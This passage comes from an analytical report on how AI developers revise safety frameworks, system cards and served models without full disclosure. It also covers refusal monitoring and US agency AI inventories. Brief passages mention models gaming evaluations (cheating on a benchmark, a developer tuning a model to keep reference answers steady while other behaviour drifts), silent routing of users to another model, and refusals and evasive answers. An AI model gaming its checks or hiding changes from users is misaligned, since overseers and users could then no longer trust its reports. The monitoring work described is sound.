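Redlines are a more reliable remedy. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions (Zhu counts seven, but the corpus contains nine versions). The redline Zhu traced, from version 3.0 to 3.1, marked fifteen passages. Six were editorial, and the other nine made up the five material changes, four of which Zhu coded as weakenings.

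Anthropic's own description would have led readers to expect less change. On its version-history page, Anthropic (2026) described two changes as clarifications, "neither of which significantly change the substance of the policy", and mentioned some smaller edits for style and clarity. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic published nothing stating whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, so readers had to work that out from the redline.

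### Which way the commitments moved

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments they materially changed. These changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. The exceptions were Meta's revision, DeepMind's version 3.1 and a small xAI revision from December 2025. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is dropped, and is 70% without the commitments that moved in both directions at once.

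The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added. With additions included, weakenings, removals and relocations make up 230 of 480 material changes, or 48%. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because both count a promise to publish an extra report the same as a promise to stop training. Meta alone added 57 commitments. Zhu warns that Naver's total is too high because its 2024 framework is public in English only as a summary. The 75% figure does show that when developers edit an existing promise, they usually loosen it.

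Developers were also less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict count, they left 70% of weakenings unannounced (130 of 187, including removals and relocations), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) and 62% of additions. Zhu reports a 2.2% probability that a gap this wide between weakenings and strengthenings would arise by chance, but that test treats every change as independent. Changes in the same revision share one announcement, so the test overstates the strength of the evidence. However, weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, seven or more would lean that way only about one time in 28.

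On the lenient count the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Most of the gap comes from partial announcements, which account for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Developers were about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as of a strengthening, but they more often omitted the direction of the change when it was a weakening. Examples of such wording are "sharpened" and "adjusting the update cadence".

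Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Staff who write a changelog may record the changes they intended and overlook the rest, or organisations may describe what they add and say less about what they loosen. The direction gap favors the second explanation, since the first gives no reason for weakenings to be less visible than strengthenings. The support is only modest because the gap depends on partial announcements. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. A team proud of a new safety report might well write about the report and forget to mention the clause it replaced.

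### How Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause quietly at first and later openly. Version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to make them safe. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model required stronger safeguards that it could not put in place immediately. Zhu codes this as a silent weakening. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0, reprinted in later editions, described the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

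Some of the promise survived in version 2.0's successors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without sufficient protection. It also required the company to pause training a new model if tests showed the model was as capable as one that needed the stronger security standard and that standard was not yet in place.

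Version 3.0 removed these requirements on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, meaning one that no single party can solve alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. For each capability threshold, the policy now lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those the whole industry would need to adopt to keep the risk low.

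In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds three reasons why the old approach had become hard to sustain. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

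Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Holden Karnofsky, in the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true, and readers who took the old promise as permanent had misread it, but this does not reduce what the company gave up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that if Anthropic could not make the commitment, no other company had a reason to.

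Anthropic replaced the promise with two conditional ones. It will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still lists the appendix on competitors.

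Zhu codes the removal of the pause as announced, but other changes in the same revision were harder to find. Anthropic had promised a comprehensive assessment whenever a model became notably better on automated tests, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of further improvements. It replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but not the removal of the computing trigger.

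Zhu is sometimes generous in the other direction, counting a change as announced when the announcement only alludes to it. Version 2.2 included the commitment "we will delete model weights" as a last resort for security, and version 3.0 does not. The announcement doesn't mention deletion. Zhu first coded the removal as partially announced, then changed it to announced because Anthropic had written that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A reader who saw only that phrase probably wouldn't guess that the deletion promise had been removed.

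Anthropic also promised in version 3.0 to record the differences from the previous version in the policy's changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. The announcement omits 27 changes, so it is a poor record of the differences, though Anthropic could argue that linking to it meets the promise.

Nine months after Anthropic removed the requirement, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Version 3.1 had made clear that the company could pause even when its policy did not require it. A tracker should record the pause as conduct and leave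 the commitment marked as removed, because Anthropic can end a voluntary pause without editing its policy.

### Replaced files and withdrawn versions

Zhu's rates cover only revisions that the developer gave a new version label. The nine files that developers replaced without changing the label are separate entries in the corpus. Most of these replacements were harmless. DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed broken text. According to Zhu's main text, two replacements made material changes, but the appendix shows two material changes in a single file, Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

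Meta replaced that file in March 2025 and kept the label "1.1". It deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered models that only equal the best existing ones. It also tied the condition for withholding a model to "a threat scenario" instead of "a catastrophic outcome". Two people could therefore both have quoted version 1.1 correctly and disagreed about which models it covered.

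A third edit in the same file is harder to classify. Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." in a definition, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu coded this as immaterial, but under Zhu's codebook, a list that forms the content of a rule defines its scope, so another coder might reasonably have called this change material too.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to meet legal requirements such as California's, poses a different problem because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts. Its changelog lists revisions on 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026. In March Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This description identifies what changed but not whether the tiers became stricter or looser, so under Zhu's rules it could count at most as a partial announcement.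 Nobody can trace the commitments behind the change without the earlier file.

The missing files also weaken one of Zhu's classifications. In version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security program, which it expected to include independent checks and testing by outside experts. Version 3.0 left this out. Zhu found a shorter passage on independent reviews in the compliance document and coded the commitment as relocated. But that passage is from the July 2026 text, and the version in force in February is one of the withdrawn files. Anthropic may have moved the commitment in February, or dropped it then and restored part of it later.

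Anthropic's automated-research threshold, meant to detect when AI greatly speeds up AI development, shows why old wording can matter. Anthropic revised it in the compliance document in June and again in July, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on updates to the threshold in the main policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anyone can compare the main policy's current threshold with its earlier wordings, but the changelog is the only remaining record of the earlier wordings in the compliance document.

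### How far to trust the coding

No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. An Anthropic Claude model helped with the first pass, and software confirmed that every quotation matched the source text. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 rows and accepted the rest after checking 45 of them and changing one. The model then repeated the whole task three times without seeing the earlier codes. On 249 rows, at least one run differed from Zhu's coding. Zhu examined those rows again, had fresh copies of the model recode them blind, and settled the remaining differences.

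These corrections cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, since it counts both groups as unannounced. The corrections mostly made the developers look better, which is some protection against the suspicion that Zhu steered the results towards the hypothesis. But the lenient rate fell 23 points just from applying the same codebook more carefully, so anyone who quotes it should explain what counts as a partial announcement.

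As a further check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Compared with Zhu's codes, the models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it. The latter scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The models chose the same code as Zhu for about 76% of the 33 changes where the question of announcement arose, so the observed disagreement was 0.24. Chance would have produced about 0.60, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.60.

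Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, and the gap in visibility between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction. Other coders found similar strict rates, 52% and 55% on the sample against Zhu's 58%, and also found that most changes are weakenings. The visibility gap needs more checking than either of these findings.

The two models agreed with each other on announcements more closely (0.79) than with Zhu. Both are Anthropic models, so they may read text in similar ways, and Anthropic wrote two of the eight revisions behind the rates, which contain 165 of the 392 changes. Anthropic's combined strict rate is 62%, against 66% for the other developers, and its lenient rate is 24%, against 35%. Anthropic may have written fuller accounts, and the data do not show that Claude favoured its maker. A recoding by people,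 or by a model from an unconnected developer, would settle the matter with little effort. Anyone can do this, because Zhu has published the sample and its instructions.

Outside evidence supports the finding about weakening. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and also noticed that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Their evidence is only partly independent, because Zhu took some of the examples that guided the coding from their tables.

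There is also no comparison group. A bank revising its terms or a hospital revising its guidelines might leave just as many changes unannounced. Without figures for such documents, Zhu's rates show that developers' accounts are incomplete, but not that AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing rules require less, since developers could meet both California's duty to justify a change and the EU Code's changelog requirement with the kind of general line that Zhu codes as a partial announcement. Strict rates were 60% for the three revisions published before California's law took effect and 67% for the five published afterwards. These are too few revisions to judge the law's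 effect, but there is no sign that it reduced silent revision.

Under the proposed duty, Microsoft's entry on its review schedule would have to read something like "Framework review: every six months, now at least every twelve. Weaker." This is about as long as what the company wrote. Anthropic's version 3.0 would have needed 86 entries, which would fill a table of several pages. That is modest work for a company that wrote an account thousands of words long.

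The coding results suggest that the duty is workable. Readers disagreed about whether an announcement was clear enough, but they almost always agreed on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. A regulator would mostly be checking the points they agreed on. In Europe, the regulator would not need new data, because the Commission's AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code.

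A developer would still decide which changes were material and could mislabel their direction. DeepMind might have listed its revised threshold as a strengthening, but a reader could have disputed that claim about a specific sentence more easily than "sharpened". Zhu would let a redline satisfy the duty because it shows every change. That seems too lenient, because a redline doesn't show whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, it would also mark nearly every line, so the reader would still have to trace the commitments by hand. Requiring both the list and the redline would be better.

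The duty would also have to cover companion documents and files replaced under an old label, or a developer could move a promise to where the rule did not apply. It would have to require developers to keep superseded versions online, because otherwise nobody could check the list of changes against the old text, which is also the problem with the changelog of Anthropic's compliance document. Developers might also write vaguer frameworks to have fewer changes to report, just as vague thresholds already protect them from accusations of breaking precise ones.

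Anthropic already keeps a record close to what Zhu proposes, though not for its commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the former goals of its safety roadmap. One was to build an internal system that found ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its reward program. The page gives the goal's full original wording and the dates Anthropic set it, completed it (6 October 2026) and removed it from the roadmap (thirteen days later). Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets and "not hard commitments", but it documented them more fully than the removal of its pause commitment.

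## System cards: does the document describe the model people use?

Each system card covers a single model, so tracking cards takes more than comparing versions of one text. If the developer publishes no card, a tracker has nothing to compare, and even a preserved card is of little use once the developer has replaced the model it describes. A tracker therefore has to record whether a card appeared, how long after release, what the developer later changed in it, and exactly which model the developer tested.

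### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but published no card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had pledged to the White House in 2023 to report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that one AI governance expert called the card "meager". Google explained in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available,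 so calling the model a preview allowed it to offer the model to the public before publishing the full report.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and did not plan to write one. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). Google's explanation was a promise that anyone could check a few weeks later, whereas OpenAI relied on its own judgement about whether the practice covered its model. That judgement may have been fair, since the White House pledge applied only to models that went beyond the state of the art. California's law now defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which leaves a company less room to decide.

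A tracker that finds no system card on a given day can't tell whether the card is late or will never be published. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after releasing the product. xAI's Grok 4 had no card on 17 July 2025, when Nolan (2025) reported on its release in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. A year later xAI, by then part of SpaceX, reportedly launched Grok 4.5 without a card too (Park, 2026, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*). A tracker should record "none found as of 17 July" and check again later, because a plain "none" becomes false once a card appears.

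To give a rate of missing cards, a tracker also has to decide which releases should have one. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813, and apparently could not tie the disclosures for the other 13 to a particular model. At about 95 releases per company, the total must include many minor variants, and few developers anywhere write cards for those. The 3.6% would probably be higher if SemiAnalysis had counted only each company's main models, though nine results available by launch would still be very few.

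### Cards edited after release

The first edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had no changelog. By 6 March 2026, Anthropic had revised the card on four dates and added a list of changes at the front. Most of the changes were small corrections. For example, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, from 83.97% to 83.73% after better cheating detection flagged three more answers.

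One edit changed the wording of a commitment. In a newer model's system card, Anthropic had promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. On 10 February it changed this to "all future frontier models", which could exclude a smaller model. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the original promise, in the card for Opus 4.5, already contained the word "frontier" and that the new card had misquoted it. If so, the edit corrected a mistake and did not weaken the commitment, and a tracker that compared only the two editions of the new card would get the wrong impression. The tracker can check Anthropic's explanation only against the card for Opus 4.5.

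Edits to the description of a test can matter as much as edits to a score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May 2026. Six days later, Anthropic corrected a test description in it from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Anyone who had copied the setup in the first edition would have limited the model to 1M tokens, while Anthropic set no limit.

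Anthropic put three editions of the Opus 4.6 card at three different web addresses. The old texts remain available, but as with safety frameworks, a monitoring program also has to watch for new addresses. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page gives a single "Updated" date for each card. For Gemini 3.1 Pro that date is 19 February 2026, the day of release. If Google revises the card and changes the date, the index will no longer show whether the card was on time.

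An automated tracker, ConductAtlas, detected an edit to the card for Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. It saved the text on 8 July and again on 14 July, with a hash of each copy (ConductAtlas, 2026). But ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) gives the "effective date" as 14 July, the day the software detected the change, while Anthropic's changelog gives 10 July. The software also counted 251 modified sentences, many of which differed only in spacing, punctuation or page breaks, so a weakened promise would be easy to miss. In September, ConductAtlas flagged OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 card because the links to related articles had changed.

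Developers could make this work easier. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose that a card should be a running record, with a standard identifier for each safety flaw the developer has fixed. They also note that cards have no common structure, so readers may struggle to compare one company's card with another's.

### Which model the card describes

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. After release, customers' software sends requests that include the model's name through an interface called an API. Some names always refer to the same snapshot, while others are aliases that the developer can point at a newer model at any time.

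Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that its results came from the final, public snapshot unless it specified otherwise. For many dangerous-capability tests, however, it reported the score of whichever snapshot scored highest, and it had tested some snapshots without safeguards. That is a cautious way to estimate risk, but some published scores may describe a model that no customer can use.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how well developers connect their published tests to the models they serve. They define a silent update as an undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour for users. The change may be to the model or to something around it, such as a safety filter or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions about version names, changelogs,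 retirement policies, safety tests and whether outsiders can repeat or monitor results.

The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Two one-point questions did not apply to Cohere, a Canadian developer, which scored 22 out of the remaining 35. Its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's, 62.9% to 62.2%.

Seven developers published numerical safety results, so the low scores do not show that companies skip testing. To find out whether those results could be linked to a model in use, Abraham and Bucknall checked each developer's latest safety evaluation against three conditions. The document had to give a unique identifier for the tested model, customers had to still be able to call that identifier, and the method had to be described in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. No developer met all three.

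OpenAI documented GPT-5 at length but did not state in the system card which snapshot had produced the results. It reported results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers could call a dated snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Someone who tested the dated model and got a different refusal rate could not tell whether OpenAI's figure was wrong or described another version. The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think was also partly about whether tests of one model covered another.

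Anthropic came closest to linking its card to the model people use. For Claude Opus 4.7, it named a fixed snapshot that customers could call and wrote in the card that it had evaluated the final released version. Abraham and Bucknall still found the link incomplete, because nobody outside the company can confirm that the model, instructions and filters on its servers match the ones it tested. That is much stricter than their scoring guide, which requires only that an outsider can connect the two from public information, so Anthropic has a fair case for a pass. The other eight developers have less excuse, since they could name the snapshot in one line of a card.

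Replicate, a service that runs other companies' models, labels each version with a hash of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall argue that a tester who records the hash can later verify that the service is running the same version. The hash does show two testers whether they requested the same version. But customers cannot inspect Replicate's servers either, so by the standard applied to Anthropic, they are still trusting the company to run the version they requested.

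One author scored all the companies. The scores are based on more than 270 rows of evidence, each with a web address, access date and quoted passage, and the team used Internet Archive captures where documents had changed. The other author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had earned similar scores. This would catch errors, but the second author did not score the companies independently. In the study of the White House pledges, two independent scorers agreed on only about three-quarters of their decisions, so a second independent scorer might well change some of the totals here by a point or two. The findings of zero are safer, because the team searched specifically for counterexamples. The paper is also inconsistent about how many developers document changes to existing models, giving four in one place and three in another.

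### Eleven models under one name

From May 2024 DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for its main model. Customers who kept sending requests to that name received a different model each time the company moved it. DeepSeek's *Change Log* gives the sequence:

| Date of entry | Model behind "deepseek-chat" |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
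| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |

A researcher who tested "deepseek-chat" on 1 August 2025 would have tested V3-0324, and one who repeated the test on 1 October would have tested V3.2-Exp, three updates later. If both reported only the name, a reader would take any difference between their results for random variation or a mistake. The name pointed to V3.1-Terminus for only a week, so a ten-day study in late September would have mixed at least two models.

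DeepSeek named each version and dated each change, so these were not silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. The log mostly covers improvements, with scores for coding, mathematics and following instructions, and no entry in the table reports a safety test. A customer could therefore learn from the log that the model had changed, but not whether it had become easier to misuse.

A version number or date in a model's name does not guarantee that requests go to that version. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September 2026, and requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" temporarily went to V4.1 Flash. In May 2025, developers on Google's forum complained that Google had redirected a dated name for Gemini 2.5 Pro to another model. One of them, posting as H_Express, wrote that Google had not officially said whether dated names were permanent.

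A single conversation can also involve more than one model. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, some requests set off a safety filter and Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this only in the system card, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Two days after the launch, the company apologised and made the switch visible. It said under 5% of sessions were affected. Anyone who had read the card closely on the first day could have raised the problem, but users could not tell which model had written a particular answer.

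Hosting services add further differences. Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Services can also round a model's numbers to run it more cheaply, which can affect its answers. Of the seven services that Abraham and Bucknall scored, only Together AI disclosed how far it had rounded them. Six of the seven earned three points out of four, so the hosting scores do little to distinguish them.

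Abraham and Bucknall propose that a developer repeat its safety tests after a large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do, update its documentation when the model's answers drift measurably, and log every change to components such as filters and system prompts. They admit that a developer could tune a model to keep its answers to the reference questions steady while its other behavior changed.

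### AI Watchman: asking the same questions every two weeks

Outsiders can also look for changes in the model's behaviour. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests which subjects models refuse to discuss. The team took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched all 421 to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results.

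Every two weeks, a program sent the pages to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me". It sent them in English, and to DeepSeek also in Chinese. Because the request is so simple, a refusal is probably due to the subject. The program counted a refusal when it found an error code or a listed phrase such as "I can't repeat". Each week it also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content. Readers can see the results and individual answers on a public website.

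Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on the Chinese sensitive topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5's lower rate matched what OpenAI had announced, but OpenAI did not announce two other shifts. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no such rise in GPT-5. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon after.

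The percentages are based on limited evidence. The 20% for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Since models can answer the same request differently each time, the team sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed every earlier fortnightly check. The repeats show that GPT-4.1 was reliably refusing some of these pages in September. How often it would have refused them in August is unknown, because the team had tried each page only once per round.

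Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. They mention a Texas bill on abortion medication, passed on 3 September, as a possible cause, but acknowledge that the shifts could be side effects of other updates. AI Watchman can therefore detect a change in behaviour, but only the developer can confirm whether a policy change caused it.

The count also misses polite evasions. When the team asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it replied by calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", which the phrase list does not count as a refusal. OpenAI has been moving its models from flat refusals towards summaries and partial answers, so GPT-5's low refusal rate may partly reflect a change in how it declines. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, though it repeated hundreds of longer pages without refusing. From 15 August the team shortened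 pages refused for length and tried again, so GPT-4.1's earlier rates are not strictly comparable with later ones.

The problem with names also affected the study by Dai and colleagues, who collected results from July to September 2025. They wrote that "deepseek-chat" pointed to V3-0324 that summer, but according to the change log, DeepSeek moved the name to V3.1 on 21 August, so their results cover at least two models. DeepSeek's refusals hardly varied, with inconsistent results on only seven pages in English and three in Chinese. That may be because a filter outside the model produces many of the refusals, as the error message "Content Exists Risk" suggests.

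### The cost of testing and the terms that restrict it

Each round of AI Watchman cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Testing all three models weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300, and repeating every question often enough to measure random variation could cost up to a hundred times as much. A cheaper design would send each page once, then repeat only the pages whose answers had changed, plus a fixed sample of unchanged ones for comparison.

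Developers' terms of service are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, though only Cohere bans it by name. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain uses that compete with their products, and a company could stretch such a clause to cover a critical test. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports said benchmarking was one of its concerns. Because OpenAI is a direct rival, we can infer little from this case about how Anthropic would treat a university team or a nonprofit. Still, a company could close an account that a tracker relies on to check it.

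Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period. If they had to notify the developer before testing, the developer could identify their account and handle its requests differently.

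## US federal agencies: tracking what government says about its own AI

US federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, whereas AI developers choose most of what they disclose. An executive order introduced this requirement near the end of the first Trump administration, and Congress later made it law. The Biden and second Trump administrations both kept it, but each changed what the lists contain. Outsiders therefore have more information about agencies than about most companies, but each year they need to check whether a change in an agency's list reflects a change in its use of AI or only in the reporting requirements.

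### What agencies must publish

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the details. Under its current memo, M-25-21 of April 2025, agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, as well as a plan for complying with the memo. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. An agency must assess the impact of such a use, provide human oversight and offer affected people a remedy or appeal. If it does not, it must stop using the system.

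An agency can waive these practices, or decide that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact is not. It must publish such decisions with a justification, according to *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton.

Compliance plans consist largely of commitments. Inventories mostly describe what an agency does, but a line about how it guards against errors in a benefits system describes a standing practice, and Zhu's rule for safety frameworks would count that as a commitment.

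OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial software in a consolidated list and certify each year that such uses exist, without an entry for each one. If an agency reclassifies a use as commercial, that use can drop off the detailed list even though staff still use the software as before.

### How the 2025 memo changed the duties

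M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memo, M-24-10. The White House (2025) announced the new memo as a revision that President Trump had ordered, but readers still had to compare the two texts to see which duties had changed, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* did.

Brookings found that agencies could still waive risk controls, but that the new memo explicitly required them to disclose each waiver to the public, a stronger duty on paper. But agencies got more time to bring risky uses into line, as the deadline moved from 1 December 2024 to April 2026. OMB also merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories of AI into the single high-impact category and changed the criteria.

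The new memo's list of high-impact uses leaves out two earlier examples, on election infrastructure and replicating a person's likeness without consent. The omission is a small weakening, because agencies must justify deciding that a listed use is not high-impact but have less to explain for an unlisted one. Under Zhu's codebook, it might still count as immaterial, like DeepMind's dropped "2x", because the list is not exhaustive.

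### The 2025 inventory

OMB released the combined inventory for 2025 in April 2026. It posted the data on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps past versions of files, so later edits are easy to trace as long as the files stay up. The inventory does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

Agencies reported 3,611 individual uses of AI in 2025, up 105% from 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the increase at nearly 70%. The percentages differ because the outlets used different totals for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, while FedScoop's percentage fits the 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The lower total is probably an early count, made before some agencies had sent in their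 lists.

Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had begun to include research projects that it had not reported before. If NASA is excluded from both years, the increase from the higher base is about 51%.

Following a single use from one year to the next is even harder. OMB requires a permanent ID for each entry so that readers can recognise it if its name changes, but some agencies do not maintain these IDs. The subject categories also changed, and the most common one in 2024, "mission enabling", gave way to science. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, pointed out that the Department of Veterans Affairs explained in 2024 how it protected veterans from harmful uses but gave less detail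 in 2025, though its protections may not have changed.

The high-impact label deserves the closest watch because it determines whether the minimum practices apply. Around the April 2026 deadline, several agencies edited their published inventories, in some cases removing the label. An agency can meet the deadline by adding safeguards, stopping the use or reclassifying it, and the final inventory alone may not show which it did. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with about 16% for the two older categories in 2024, though the new criteria make the comparison inexact.

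Agencies put another 110 uses in a new class, "presumed high impact but determined not to be". Many argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, called that test "extremely narrow". Friedler would ask whether the AI was part of the decision. That is easier to establish, because people usually combine an AI system's output with other information when they decide.

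### Checks from Stanford and the Government Accountability Office

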